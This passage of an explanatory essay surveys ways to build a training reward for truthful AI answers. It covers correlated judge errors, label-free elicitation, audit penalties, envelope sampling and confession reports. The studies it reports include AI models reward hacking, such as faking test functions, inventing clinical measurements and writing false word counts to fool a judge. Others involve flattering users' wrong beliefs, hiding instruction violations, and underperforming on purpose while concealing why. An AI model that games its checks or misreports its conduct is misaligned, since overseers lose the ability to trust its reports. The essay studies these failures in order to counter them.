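If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found only a small benefit from choosing models from different developers to lower the correlation. With one kind of truth probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, that difference would reduce the share from 9.8% to 8.2%, but the measured share fell only to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A varied pool makes it harder to tailor a lie to particular peers, but it helps much less with errors that the whole pool shares.

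Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

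Some shared errors can be detected without labels. A model that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the opposite claim must be wrong about one of them. If two models do this on the same pair of claims, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. In the case where 37% of the jointly accepted claims were false, this method could establish only that at least 11% were. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so neither model contradicted itself.

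### Consistency within a single model

A developer can also look for consistency among one model's judgments of many different claims. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It gives a large set of claims the labels "true" and "false" so that the model can predict each label from all the others. If *D* is the labelled set, the method looks for a high value of

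$$U(D) = \alpha\,\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a claim, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its label and α sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that early mistakes don't trap it. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

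Wen and colleagues compared this with training on labels from other sources. The figures show accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Correct labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Checking arithmetic solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the gender task, so the labels brought out an ability that human raters could not have taught. The results on misconceptions are also encouraging, because a model that had simply absorbed popular beliefs should have done badly, but the researchers could not check whether Llama's training text included TruthfulQA's answers.

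The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. Those scores came from another reward model, so they show that ICM can replace human labels in producing answers a reward model rates highly, but not that it made the answers truer.

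Labels can be consistent without following the intended concept. Giving every claim the same label makes each one easy to predict, and on a task that compared answers for helpfulness, the search nearly always produced such uniform labels unless the researchers penalised contradictions. ICM also did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun, because that rule was unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem.

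A more serious failure occurs when some other property is more prominent to the model than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods on such cases, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Performance also fell on arithmetic problems when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Labels based on what people believe could be just as consistent as labels based on what is true, and the two sets would mostly match.

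*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which methods like ICM succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. A developer who can't check the answers may not know whether it does. Canavan and colleagues also tried adding a few easy questions with known answers and combining several label-free predictors. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably.

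## What a reward function aimed at truth would need

Label-free methods recovered the truth in some tests and sorted claims by political leaning in others. A developer with no labels can't tell which has happened. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They consider everything a developer could record while training a policy against a fixed checker, including the prompts, answers, verdicts and the policy's weights. This record would be the same whether every accepted answer was right or many were wrong, because nothing in the training depends on the difference. If the right and wrong answers among the accepted ones were swapped, the record would stay the same, but an update that had made falsehoods rarer would now make truths rarer. So no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer falsehoods without losing true answers.

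The theorem rules out only a guarantee that a label-free method will find the truth. Such a method may still succeed if the model represents the truth prominently enough, but the developer needs some trustworthy labels to confirm that it has.

### Six tests

A reward function aimed at truth would have to pass six tests:

1. Does the developer have a sample of answers with labels more reliable than the reward itself, and know how often those labels are wrong?
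2. Does the false acceptance rate stay low while the policy trains against the reward?
3. Does a relevant, complete answer earn more than silence or a string of true trivia?
4. Does the policy earn more by stating its uncertainty than by bluffing?
5. Does the reward cover questions that have no answer key?
6. Can the developer afford to grade every answer in a training run?

A judge's accuracy before training is weak evidence that it will pass the second test. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, start from a standard formula for the policy that RLHF reaches if training runs to completion. In the notation used earlier for RLHF, it is

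$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers contain a kind of falsehood that the judge scores one point above a good answer, and the judge makes no other mistakes. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of that falsehood by *e*⁴, or about 55. Its share of answers rises from 2% to 53%, even though the judge scored 98% of the starting model's answers correctly.

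The table gives a rough verdict on each method from the earlier sections.

| Method | Trusted labels | Holds up under training | Rewards relevance | Rewards stated doubt | Works without a key | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people or an AI judge | No | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes | With an AI judge or reward model |
| Answer keys, tests, proof checkers | Yes | Mostly | No | No | No | Yes |
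| Forecasts | Yes | Mostly | No | With a scoring rule | Future events only | Yes |
| Scoring rules for confidence | Someone must supply them | As well as the labels do | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Document checks | For support, not truth | Partly | Only with a judge | Partly | Where documents exist | Fairly |
| Judge with a trained critic | No | In mathematics | Possibly | No | Untested | Fairly |
| Probes | From a fact-checker | In one short run | Partly | Partly | Where the model knows the answer | Yes |
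| Agreement between models | No | Rarely tested | No | No | Yes, but unreliably | Yes |

No method passes every test, so a workable design would have to combine several. Answer keys are reliable but cover few questions, while judges can cover almost all questions but are easy to persuade.

### Combining the methods

A combined design could check each claim with the method that suits it. Suppose someone asks whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump. A program can redo the running-cost calculation in the answer, and a document check can confirm the size of the government grant. It takes expert judgment to tell whether a heat pump would keep an old stone house warm, so an AI judge could decide that after reading a critic's objections. Whether the change is worth the money depends on what the person values, so the reward for truth should leave that part out.

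Adding up the verdicts would again reward padding, which raised the scores of policies trained on document checks. A safer rule would give no credit for true claims that don't help answer the question and deduct points for omitting claims that a good answer needs. This rule still depends on a judge of relevance, and such judges make many mistakes, as Amatya and colleagues' automatic filter did. A policy might also learn to avoid the stricter checks by wording factual claims as opinions, so someone would have to check how the system classified the claims.

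An answer can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of their own research would greatly change their view of the subject. A reward function could include such questions. The answers to these questions are also true or false, and an auditor can check a few by doing the research.

Most of these checks are cheap and fallible, so experts also need to investigate a random sample of answers. Checking 5% of the 248,000 answers in the example training run would cost $930,000 at the earlier figure of $75 per answer. An AI judge could grade the rest for less than $2,500 at a cent per answer.

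The audits also measure how often the judge accepts false answers. If half the answers are false and the judge accepts 65% of those, the 12,400 audits would estimate that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points over the whole run. But the rate can change after every update, and a batch of 1,000 answers would include only about 25 audited falsehoods, so an estimate from one batch could easily be wrong by 19 points in either direction. The developer would therefore notice a gradual change much sooner than a sudden one.

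### How large the penalty has to be

Audits can also deter false answers. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer or an abstention earns 0, and the judge accepts a share *f* of false answers. Auditors check a random share *a* of all answers, and any falsehood they catch earns −*L* instead of the judge's reward. A false answer then earns (1 − *a*)*f* − *aL* on average, which is less than an abstention earns when

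$$L > \frac{(1-a)f}{a} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.65}{0.05} = 12.35$$

With *f* at 65% and 5% of answers audited, the penalty must exceed about 12.4. It has to rise if false answers become more convincing, but a penalty above 19 would be enough even if the judge accepted every false answer.

A penalty of 12.4 deters only answers that the policy knows to be false. If the judge accepts 80% of true answers and auditors confirm every true answer they check, a true answer earns 0.81 on average. A false one earns almost exactly 0 at this penalty, so even a guess with a small chance of being right pays better than abstaining. To make the policy abstain below a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty has to be

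$$L = 12.35 + 16.2\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last column of the next table shows how often auditors could fail true answers before a policy that was certain and correct would no longer benefit from answering.

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a caught falsehood | Auditor error at which true answers stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 | 55% |
| 75% | 61 | 26% |
| 90% | 158 | 10% |
| 99% | 1,616 | 1% |

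Auditors therefore have to be roughly as reliable as the confidence threshold they enforce. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 100 for wrong medical diagnoses, which corresponds to a threshold of 99% if every error is penalized. If auditors checked only 5% of answers, the penalty would have to be about 1,600, and auditors who wrongly failed more than 1% of true diagnoses would teach the policy never to give a diagnosis.

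If auditors miss 20% of falsehoods at random, the minimum penalty needed to deter them rises from 12.4 to 15.7, which is easy to correct for. If auditors always accept a particular falsehood, it earns an average reward of 0.67, and no penalty will deter it because the auditors never apply one.

A policy that faces heavy penalties may also abstain on questions it could answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply when needless abstentions were not penalised, and that penalising them restored much of the loss. The combined design could penalise abstention in the same way, but only on questions the developer knows the policy can answer.

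Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that the way GRPO rescales rewards limits the effect of a large penalty. In a group of eight answers, a single caught falsehood can't have an advantage below about −2.5, however large the penalty. The other seven all get nearly the same positive advantage, including any falsehoods the auditors didn't check.

### Choosing which answers to audit

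Li and colleagues tested audits on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote programs and could cheat by supplying its own version of the function that ran the tests. About 24% of its answers were cheats when the audits began. The audits ran the full set of tests on about a third of the accepted answers. A passing program earned a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5.

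| Accepted answers that the auditor checked | Share of cheats in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers chosen at random | 46–56% |
| All those for randomly chosen questions | 36–52% |
| All those for the questions with the fewest accepted answers | Near zero |

Random audits failed although they used about twice as many labels as the successful method, which audited questions with few accepted answers. Much of the difference comes from GRPO, which reinforces an accepted answer more when fewer answers to the same question are accepted. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and an undetected cheat had an advantage of 3.75 if it was the only accepted answer, compared with 0.56 if 12 were accepted. The successful method therefore caught the cheats that training would have reinforced most.

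Even this method failed when the auditor checked only a tenth of the accepted answers. Raising the penalty to −11.5 reduced cheating to 2% for a while, but cheating rose to 10% by the end of the run and 45% soon afterwards. Two variants that increased each audit's effect on the policy update, instead of the penalty, worked with the same share of answers audited, though Li and colleagues ran each only once. An audit rate of 5% may therefore be too low if the developer relies on penalties alone.

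Moya and colleagues had more success with random audits because they changed the training update. They calculated which change to the policy would make the audited falsehoods less likely, removed the part that would slow the growth in overall acceptance, and added the rest to the normal update. Their small model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the checker tested only the last two. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct. With the modified update and audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

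Both experiments used small models and tasks with one main way to cheat, so a few audits could reveal most of the problem. Both also used an auditor that was easy to run and never wrong, which nobody has for medicine or history. A developer who used targeted audits would still need to audit some answers at random, because answers chosen for their likely effect on training give a biased estimate of the judge's error rate.

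### Labelling the answers that training will favour

Another option is to repair the judge before training starts. Developers often have experts label some of the starting model's answers, then revise the judge wherever it disagrees with them. If the judge overrates a rare kind of falsehood, a small sample will probably not contain it. *Envelope sampling*, Dandapanthula and colleagues' method, looks for these cases in five steps:

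1. Train a temporary policy against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample its answers, keeping a larger share of those it rarely gives.
3. Have experts label the sample.
4. Revise the judge to match the labels.
5. Train the original model against the revised judge.

The temporary policy behaves as the final one would have, so its answers show which of the judge's errors training would exploit. Favouring its rarer answers in the sample guards against errors in answers that might become common once the first errors are gone. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this sample gives the lowest upper limit on the worst-case loss from training on an imperfect reward, if the true reward and the revised judge are both close to the original judge.

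They tested the method on a model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes for being complete, which included having measurements such as blood pressure, so the model could score well by inventing measurements. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing just eight labelled notes.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score (0 to 1) |
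|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The method prevented most of the damage, but the trained model was barely better than the untrained one. The quality score and the labels came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than physicians, so the revised judge may miss any kind of error that Terra consistently misses.

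A second experiment used general-knowledge questions where the user believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and training against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. After 256 labels on envelope samples, it was 2.1%. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and the labels corrected the judge on the same questions used to measure the error. The experiment therefore shows that the method finds the judge's mistakes quickly, but it doesn't show that correcting a judge on some questions improves it on others.

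### Confessions

The policy may also have information about its own errors that no auditor has. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to use it. After answering, the model is asked to write a confession, a report in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the report for honesty alone, and neither grade affects the other. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for the answer and earns another for the report.

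OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, then gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of cases. The total includes cases where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported is higher. For example, if the model had misbehaved in 22% of cases, it would have failed to admit one violation in five.

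Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Cheating on the answer earns more reward on average. If a lie in the report would also succeed half the time, the model still does better by confessing as long as the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time. Convincing the grader should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

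In one experiment that supports this argument, a model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and a weak judge graded both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by putting a false word count after each sentence, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. A reward can apparently pass the second test even when the model knows how to fool the judge, provided the truth is easier to demonstrate than a lie.

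That condition may not hold for subtler misconduct. Suppose the grader has a 1% chance of noticing that a confession omits some complicated tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding a full account and marking it inaccurate. The model would then do better by omitting the tampering. Barak and colleagues also note that a model might be honest about everything in the report but omit problems that nobody knew to ask about. After further training, confessions improved on most of their tests but seemed to get worse on a test for deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

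Confessions do little about honest mistakes, such as a model's belief that the seasons come from the Earth's distance from the Sun. OpenAI found that nearly all the missing admissions came from genuine confusion, for example when the model hadn't realised its error.

If the combined design sent auditors to the answers that the model confesses are doubtful, a confession could lead to the answer losing its reward, and training could teach the model not to report its doubts. A developer could instead use the confessions to find faults in the judge and repair it before the next run, without penalising the answers that revealed them.

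### Who decides what is true

In the combined design, 12,400 expert labels constrain a policy that writes 248,000 answers. This makes the audits affordable but gives the auditors a lot of influence. Suppose a government controls the labels and, to conceal a famine, has auditors mark every accurate report of it as false. At the penalty for a 50% confidence threshold, an accurate report would lose 0.67 points on average, even if the judge still accepted 80% of such reports. The policy would learn to keep quiet about the famine or deny it.

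Evans and colleagues warn in *Truthful AI* that political interests could capture the bodies that evaluate AI statements and use them for censorship or propaganda. They also worry that a mistaken ruling could become permanent unintentionally, because AI systems would stop making the statements that might have led people to question it. Training would make this worse, because a model that has learned to avoid the rejected answer gives auditors no reason to reconsider their ruling.

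They recommend that evaluators hear evidence in favour of a statement before ruling against it, publish much of their reasoning, and keep reviewing their decisions without giving much weight to precedent. They also suggest copying features of courts, Wikipedia and prediction markets. Their rules would target only egregious falsehoods and let AI systems put forward unusual views, as long as the systems express suitable doubt. A system could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost everyone disagrees, including nearly all scientists.

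These safeguards should help honest evaluators correct their mistakes. They offer less protection against a government or company that can appoint the evaluators, since it could probably change the procedures too. Having several independent groups label the same answers would make it harder for any one interest to control the labels, and would reveal where the groups disagree. A developer could then leave the disputed claims out of the reward, or reward only an accurate description of the dispute. But an interest group could exploit this rule by disputing a well-established fact, such as that smoking causes cancer, until it no longer counted towards the reward.

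Labels also need dates, because expert advice can change. In 2000, American paediatricians advised parents to keep peanuts away from high-risk children until the age of three. A large trial in 2015 found that introducing peanuts early prevented most peanut allergies in such children. A reward function that still used labels from 2000 would have penalised the better advice. Experts therefore need to keep reviewing the labels in a trusted sample after the first training run.

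### Rewarding honesty instead

One way to reduce the evaluators' power is to reward the model for stating what it believes. Nobody would then have to rule on whether there was a famine, and a captured panel would have no official truth to enforce. The reward could also cover questions that nobody can answer yet. Unlike an answer key, it would not train the model to contradict its beliefs.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard, partly because a developer could get around an honesty rule by giving a system false beliefs, perhaps only while it talks to customers. A sales assistant that sincerely believed its product had no side effects would pass every honesty check. A government could also intervene earlier, by controlling the training text to influence what the model believed about a famine.

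They still think that certifying honesty could form part of a wider standard, and the evidence from audits and confessions supports rewarding both truth and honest reporting. Rewarding truth is better when auditors are trustworthy, because it catches sincere mistakes as well as lies. When auditors aren't trustworthy, or nobody knows the answer, a separate reward for an honest report at least avoids teaching the policy to repeat the auditors' opinions. But graders can check that report only against evidence of what the model did or computed. If the model reports a belief about why a government fell, that evidence would have to come from its activations, and probes can't yet reliably distinguish what a model believes from what it expects people to believe.
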